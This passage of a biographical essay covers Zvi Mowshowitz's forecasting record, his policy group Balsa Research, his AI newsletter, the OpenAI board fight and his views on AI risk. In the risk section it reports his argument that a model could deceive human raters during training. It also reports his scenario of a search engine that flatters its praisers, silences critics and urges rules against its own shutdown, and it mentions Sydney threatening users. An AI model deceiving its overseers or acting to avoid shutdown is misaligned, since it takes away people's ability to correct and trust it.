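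He had been less careful with the Alpha variant, giving a 70% chance of a large American wave between March and May 2021 that never came. In the Omicron post, he said that about 45% would have been better and that he had paid too little attention to the seasons, among other things.

The bet with Karnofsky also went wrong. In December 2021, Mowshowitz thought there was a 70% chance that Omicron would sweep through the United States by March and more or less end the pandemic. Karnofsky put it at 50%, because he had heard several such predictions before and all had failed. They agreed to count all American cases from January 2022 to the end of February 2023. If at least 75% of them came in the first two months, Karnofsky would pay $40, and otherwise Mowshowitz would pay $60. Mowshowitz needed a 60% chance of winning to break even, so by his own estimate each man stood to gain an average of $10.

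Karnofsky won. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had ended up 98% sure that he would, on the question *Will Holden win his Bet with Zvi about Omicron* (2022). For Mowshowitz to win, the last twelve months could have at most a third as many cases as the first two, which meant the average month had to fall to one eighteenth of its earlier level. He could easily have been right that Omicron was the last great wave and still lost. Mowshowitz later connected his mistake with the question of what counted as Omicron. That explanation seems wrong, because under the terms of the bet, treating later subvariants as new strains could at best have cancelled it.

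Alexander's first forecasting contest used twenty questions from April 2020. Answering 50% to everything would have scored zero, and a perfect set of answers about 14. Mowshowitz finished barely above zero, and only after a late rule change, but Alexander and a third entrant finished below zero. All three had been at least 80% sure that the presidential election would be called within a day. Mowshowitz beat Alexander again on the 2021 questions. *Grading My 2021 Predictions* points out that Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's answers first, as he had in 2020, and that prediction markets beat them both.

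For 2022, Alexander and two colleagues collected 508 entries on 71 questions, allowing entrants at most five minutes of research per question. Alexander (2023), in *Who Predicted 2022*, lists Mowshowitz in 54th place, ahead of about 89% of the field. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, beat 84%. Prediction markets beat all but two of the entrants, though bettors had no limit on research. One of Mowshowitz's misses was a 70% chance that the World Health Organization would name another Covid variant of concern in 2022. *22 predictions we made in 2022, and the 6 we got wrong* (2022), a Vox article, confirms that it didn't.

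He is a better forecaster than most people who enter such contests. But with the Alpha wave, the bet and the missing variant, each time he put 70% on something dramatic that didn't happen.

### Balsa Research

Mowshowitz had been complaining about government rules for well over a year when he saw Ryan Petersen, who ran the logistics company Flexport, get one changed. In October 2021, dozens of container ships were waiting to unload at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Petersen toured the port by boat and then posted a series of tweets complaining about, among other things, a local limit on how high container yards could stack containers. Long Beach relaxed the limit that day.

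In *An Unexpected Victory*, Mowshowitz called this a miracle and wanted to know how to make it happen again. Everyone he talked to had been shocked, because they had not thought the system could notice that one of its rules was stupid and destructive.

There is little sign that the change helped the port. A commenter on *Paths Forward* pointed out that the number of ships waiting had peaked at 80 on October 24 and was still 77 on November 8. Mowshowitz later agreed that nobody could definitely link the change to any fall in the backlog. He noted that Los Angeles had not changed its rule, and he still thought better rules from the start would have prevented much of the trouble. However much the change helped, the lesson he drew was that one person with a clear, specific request had got a government to act.

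Mowshowitz launched Balsa Research on September 25, 2022, according to LessWrong's *Project Announcement* page. He founded it with Moshe Looks and Alyssa Vance, who had also worked at MetaMed. They planned to look for ways to improve federal policy, pay academics to measure the costs and benefits, draft the legislation and get it to candidates. He spent little time on the name because he had learned from MetaMed that it wasn't worth obsessing over.

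In *Balsa FAQ* (2022), Mowshowitz admitted that most policy projects fail. He thought they focused too much on raising money and growing, and said Balsa would concentrate on "cutting the enemy", a swordsman's phrase for directing every move at the goal. Balsa Research's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes another problem, diffuse benefits. If a law costs everyone a few dollars and makes a few companies rich, the companies will fight for it and hardly anyone will fight against it. Balsa hoped to act as a special interest group for the general public.

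One sceptical reader noted that well-funded groups had been trying for decades to change some of the laws Mowshowitz had in mind. Another complained that he had never properly accounted for MetaMed's failure. Mowshowitz had said that even a 2% chance of a clear and major policy win would make the project attractive, though he did not offer 2% as his estimate.

### The Jones Act

He narrowed the plan in *Balsa Update and General Thank You* (December 2023). He dropped a planned technology arm and any attempt to influence elections, and chose the Jones Act as the first major target. This 1920 law reserves shipping between US ports for ships built, owned and crewed by Americans. He put off work on housing and on the National Environmental Policy Act, under which opponents of a building project can sue over its paperwork. He wanted to replace that paperwork with an independent cost-benefit analysis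 and a vote by the people affected. He decided to stay out of AI policy, where he thought it better to support existing groups than to start another.

He expected repealing the Jones Act to produce gains large enough to fully compensate the few losers. The main opposition came from unions, and he hoped to reach a deal with them. To get numbers that congressional staff would trust, Balsa put out a call in 2024 for academic studies of the law's economic effects. It has since funded two studies and put out a second call for research on the effects on workers.

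Supporters of the Jones Act say the country needs shipyards and trained sailors in case of war. Balsa Research's *Current Thinking Around the Jones Act* answers that sailors can't train without ships to work on. By making American ships so expensive, the law has reduced the fleet to a few routes where customers have no alternative. Balsa counts only 93 ships that qualify, and notes that 4% of American domestic goods travel by water, compared with 28% in Europe.

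This is good evidence that the Act has failed to maintain a large merchant fleet, but not that repeal would produce a larger one. In one example from a 2025 public hearing, a shipping company faced a price of about $40 million for an American-built ship instead of $10 million. At prices like that, the yards might lose most of their remaining commercial orders if the law no longer protected them. Compensation would help the workers but would not preserve shipbuilding capacity for the navy. A convincing case for repeal needs another way to pay for that capacity, such as a direct subsidy, and an estimate of its cost.

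### The port-fee hearings

Balsa's clearest chance to influence policy came in early 2025, when the US Trade Representative, the office that handles trade policy, proposed fees of several million dollars when certain ships, mainly Chinese-built ones, brought goods to American ports. It also proposed that 20% of American seaborne exports travel on American-built ships. Nearly everyone objected to the fees, but Balsa Research's *Springtime in DC* (2025) describes the group's growing alarm that hardly anyone was talking about the export rule.

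American-built ships could carry only about 2% of the country's exports. If those exports had to make up a fifth of the total, total exports could be no more than 10% of their current level. American yards took an average of 52 months to deliver an ocean-going cargo ship, so building more ships could not have solved the problem quickly. A sixty-page analysis backed by a large group of trade associations identified the shortage, but its estimates assumed that the missing ships existed. Balsa Research now says on its home page that the rule would have capped exports at about 2% of current volume, but its own figures imply 10%.

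Balsa's main employee testified on March 26, 2025, before officials from eleven departments and agencies. Almost sixty people spoke over two days, and about a sixth of them supported the proposals, mostly on behalf of unions, shipbuilders and states where those groups are powerful. A month later, the Trade Representative dropped the export rule for everything except liquefied natural gas.

Balsa gave itself 1 to 3% of the credit, which seems reasonable. The official summary mentions comments about the shortage of American ships, but several other groups had also raised the shortage, and the whole package met enormous opposition. Balsa later filed a second comment, arguing that a planned tariff on Chinese crane parts would encourage ports to buy whole cranes from China. In November 2025, a trade deal suspended all the measures for a year.

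Balsa Research's *Keeping Up Against the Joneses* (2025) describes a small operation that spent about $143,000 in 2025, including $87,000 on wages for two part-time workers and $45,000 on research grants. Mowshowitz advises it without pay. Most of the money comes from readers of his blog, and the group says it isn't beholden to any foundation, company or government. That year it published a short overview of the domestic shipping industry and an analysis of what each of its 93 ships does. It also held more than forty conversations with shipping companies, port executives and congressional staff. Work on exports delayed its main project, a set of briefings for policymakers on the case for reform, and it expected two economic studies in 2026.

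Balsa Research has become less ambitious since 2022, when its founders wanted to manage every step from the research to the new law. By April 2026, it said it did no lobbying and did not try to create the political conditions for reform. It expects rising costs and other outside pressures to undo the Jones Act eventually, and wants to have the research and a draft bill ready when they do.

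## Full-time writing on AI since 2023

Mowshowitz was already writing about AI every week when he decided to keep Balsa out of AI policy. The subject had long been close to his interests. He explains in his welcome post that Yudkowsky wrote the sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, hoping that people who learned to think well in general would also think well about AI. In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI usually means AI that does most valuable work better than people. Mowshowitz answered the list in a detailed post that year, and when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT a few months later, he covered the tricks users found on the first day to get around its rules.

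The weekly series began in February 2023 with *AI #1*, a post about Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft and OpenAI had released in the search engine Bing. Sydney threatened users, insisted that the year was still 2022 and declared its love for a New York Times reporter. Mowshowitz justified the post with a screenshot of his open browser tabs and called himself "an amateur here the same way I am one everywhere else".

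The first issue came out in the same month as the full release of Emergents. The game closed that spring, so writing was probably his main work from about then. By 2026 he was publishing around five posts a week, and he wrote on the blog's about page that he now considered himself a journalist. He has hardly missed a week. After a few days off in November 2026, he went back to working seven days a week, and Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that he was still behind.

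### The weekly posts

The first issue, including comments, runs to about 107,000 characters, or roughly 18,000 words. Nearly all of it concerns Sydney. Mowshowitz worked through examples that a LessWrong user had collected, then the newspaper stories, Microsoft's response and a long list of other people's opinions. He mostly left out technical matters and anything more than a week old.

To explain how Microsoft had ended up with such a chatbot, Mowshowitz quoted in full a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer he thought was better than him at that kind of analysis. Gwern guessed correctly that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Gwern also guessed that Microsoft had rushed it out without the usual training on human ratings.

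*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the week of November 19 in thirty sections, all but one with a short description in the table of contents. The order hardly changes from week to week. Mowshowitz starts with "mundane utility", his name for the ordinary usefulness of language models, then moves on to new models, test scores, fake images and hacking. Money, chips and regulation come next, followed by alignment, a section called "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone", and jokes. He says on the about page that he hopes readers who come to find out which model to use will stay for the part about catastrophe, though he encourages everyone to skip around and puts the sections he thinks most important in bold.

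The sources have also changed, and much of *AI #195* consists of posts on X with his comments, alongside company announcements and podcasts. Mowshowitz covers the biggest stories in separate posts, and the weekly issue only links to them. He did this with that week's three main stories in *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the roundup is now partly an index to his other writing. Even so, an issue can be too long for one post, and in 2025 he had to publish *AI #132* in two parts.

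Mowshowitz barely mentioned government in the first issue. Near the end, he predicted that the regulations most likely to pass would miss the real problems, and noted that he had used the word "regulation" nowhere else in the post. He also declined to discuss what readers could do, beyond not making things worse. *AI #195* has a regular section called "The Quest for Sane Regulations", and another that points readers to work as congressional staff and to a protest that day at Anthropic, whose model Claude he mostly uses.

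### The fight over OpenAI's board

The AI post Mowshowitz recommends first is about the dispute between OpenAI's board and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board fired Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. By the following Wednesday, Altman had a deal to return under a new board.

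Mowshowitz first published *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, which listed what was known with as little interpretation as he could manage. On November 22 he gave his explanation in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*. He later said he had slightly more than zero private sources, but all the key information was public.

His explanation starts with OpenAI's structure. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its only real powers were to hire or fire the chief executive and to choose its own members. Altman and his ally Greg Brockman held two of the six seats. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo wanted OpenAI to move more cautiously than Altman did. The sixth member was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, whom Altman expected to stay on his side. Firing Altman took four votes, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo needed Sutskever's.

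The New York Times then reported that Altman had reprimanded Toner over an academic paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and that senior staff had afterwards discussed removing her. Her removal would have left a board of five, including Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Mowshowitz concluded that Altman was trying to take control of the board and that the directors acted while they still had a majority. He also cited other public reports that might have alarmed them, including one about Altman's attempt to raise tens of billions of dollars from Saudi investors for a chip company.

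Several readers on LessWrong asked why the board's only choices were to fire Altman or let him take over, when it could have filled its empty seats with sympathetic people. One objected that Mowshowitz's account depended on the quarrel over the paper having set everything off, which the Times had implied but never stated. Another thought he had been careful to separate evidence from inference everywhere except in claiming that Altman started the conflict.

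Later reporting supports the central claim. The best evidence came in March 2025 from Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, whose findings Mowshowitz went through one by one in *OpenAI #12*. Hagey reported that Altman had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, though McCauley had said no such thing. She also reported that Altman had told the board that a safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4 when it had approved one, and that Microsoft had tested Sydney in India without the panel's approval and nobody had informed the board. Mowshowitz thought Altman's false claim about McCauley was enough on its own to justify firing him.

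Mowshowitz had missed the role of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In 2024 the New York Times named her and Sutskever as major sources of the board's information, which she strongly denied, as Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI: The Board Expands*. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati.

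That testimony also makes the case against Altman look weaker than it does in Mowshowitz's summary. Sutskever had not checked several of Murati's claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Mowshowitz had dismissed Toner's paper as trivial and thought it wrong even to rebuke her for it. Sutskever, who voted to fire Altman, testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and that he had at one point supported her leaving. If Hagey is right, though, what Altman told Sutskever about McCauley may have influenced him.

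Mowshowitz's account has shifted more than he admits. In 2025 he wrote that the board fired Altman for ordinary misconduct as chief executive, and that Altman's allies had spread a false story that the firing was about AI safety. His 2023 post said that the fight was over control, but it also discussed at length the directors' worries about speed and safety. In 2023 he thought Altman had played the politics "masterfully", but by 2025 he thought Altman had won because the board played badly. He now called it an epic blunder that Altman had earlier let three allies leave the board without replacing them. He had also hoped that the new directors would be a check on Altman, but by 2025 he had concluded that Altman effectively controlled the company.

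He asked Claude whether the firing was justified, assuming Hagey's article was accurate, and reported that Claude agreed with him. A reader replied that a chatbot would probably say yes to any question put that way.

### His view of the risk

Mowshowitz writes that we will all die unless we solve "a bunch of impossibly hard problems on the first try". The phrase "on the first try" comes from Yudkowsky's list. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if developers get the goals wrong in an AI system capable of taking control, nobody may be able to correct the mistake.

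Mowshowitz doesn't expect the usual training methods to be good enough. In *AI #1* he discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that score well. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent model could get high scores by deceiving the raters, who would think the training had worked.

He also described how people might lose control to a system no smarter than Sydney. In his scenario, an AI search engine learns from its training data to be friendly to people who are friendly to it. People who praise it online get more flattering search results about themselves, so companies start praising it too, and critics become afraid to speak. Eventually the search engine's answers call for rules against shutting it down, because its training data suggests that someone in such a conversation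 would say this. The search engine doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. Mowshowitz thought the scenario unlikely and offered it only to show how much humans might contribute to their own loss of control.

In 2023 he wrote that there was no known viable plan for dealing with the risks of AI, and that most people who thought they were making AI safer were speeding it up. Nearly four years later, *AI #195* has a section called "There Is No Plan", in which he invites any AI company with a better plan to tell him. His estimates of when advanced AI will arrive have moved in both directions. In 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, he expected advanced AI to take somewhat longer than he had thought but considered the danger greater, according to *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview. His reasons were American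 policy on selling chips to China and problems that reinforcement learning was causing for alignment. By November 2026 he thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but also that they might not. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) gave thanks in *AI #196* that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".

He has become more interested in what governments can do. In December 2023 he wrote a Vox article headlined "We're still in a fight for survival when it comes to AI safety", and at the time he considered President Biden's executive order the most important American government action on AI. He now says that the order and the international AI summits essentially failed. In *AI #195* he still urged readers not to give up on government action. He advised asking whether a pause in AI development would be desirable before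 asking how to bring one about. This separates the objection that a pause is undesirable from the objection that it can't be enforced, which people often conflate.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known case against arguments like these in March 2023. He argued that nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen their effects, and that the same is true of AI. He concluded that any particular forecast about AI, including extinction, was unlikely to come true, and that the sensible course was to accept the uncertainty and go ahead, especially since rival countries would. Mowshowitz agreed that the future was very hard to predict but denied that this made extinction a remote possibility. He argued that many different scenarios end in extinction once people build things more capable than themselves.

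Cowen's argument seems to prove too much, since it counts equally against the forecast that humans will stay in charge. It is stronger against anyone who claims to know the odds precisely. Mowshowitz kept his reply on his 2026 list of recommended posts, commenting that both sides probably think their arguments still apply.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that safety there was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading Mowshowitz or LessWrong. He said many people worked on it, though he saw more attention to practical risks. Mowshowitz had already conceded part of this in *OpenAI #12*, where he wrote that OpenAI still had many excellent safety researchers and had handled its releases more responsibly than Meta, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Practical risks are not the ones that worry Mowshowitz most, so French-Owen's observation also partly supports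 his complaint.

He also argues with people much closer to his own position. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the big debate of that week was over an essay by Scott Alexander, which he had answered in a post calling it "deeply confused".

### Readers and income

Everything on the blog is free, and on the about page Mowshowitz begs readers not to buy a subscription unless they want to give him money and can afford to. He also works as a consultant for $1,000 an hour, with a two-hour minimum, or $500 an hour for non-commercial projects he thinks clearly do good. Clients can hire him to write a post, which usually takes him about three hours if he already knows what he wants to say.

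The about page gives no subscriber count, and most of the evidence for his influence comes from him. In *AI #196* he wrote that many people were listening to his advice in public and in private, and that others now trusted him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. There is also some outside evidence. In July 2026, TechCrunch cited him in an article about a security breach involving OpenAI at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. French-Owen's remark suggests that engineers at OpenAI know his work, or at least expect their readers to.

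His readership probably has a limit, as a commenter on *AI #1* pointed out. The commenter compared his Covid posts with those of the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, who left out detail and changed some minds. Sharing Mowshowitz's AI posts with ordinary friends, the commenter said, would only damage the sharer's credibility.

### What he thinks has lasted

Mowshowitz admits that his writing is long, dense and intimidating, and tells new subscribers not to read all of it. He publishes quickly and does not fully check everything, so he often corrects posts after publication. Email readers don't see these corrections unless he mentions them in a later post. He also shortens and tidies quotations from other people, usually without marking the changes, and advises readers to check the original where it matters.

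The other drawback is that posts about AI go out of date. When Mowshowitz revised his list of best posts in 2026, he decided that events had overtaken five of the eleven AI posts he had chosen in 2023. These covered the executive order, the British AI summit, Google's Gemini 1.0 model, an early AI agent called AutoGPT and AI companies' own safety policies. The six that he thinks still hold up are mostly arguments or advice, apart from "The Battle of the Board". They include the replies to Yudkowsky and Cowen, practical advice for people worried about AI, and an explanation of why expecting powerful AI offers no easy way to get rich from interest rates. In another, "The Dial of Progress", he suggests that some well-meaning people oppose every AI safety measure because they think society can only turn progress as a whole up or down.

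Most of the newer posts he added are about events, such as the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, which he called potentially the largest theft in history. He admits that recency bias may explain one of his choices. He believes that many sections of the weekly issues are still useful, but finding them would require reading through nearly two hundred issues.
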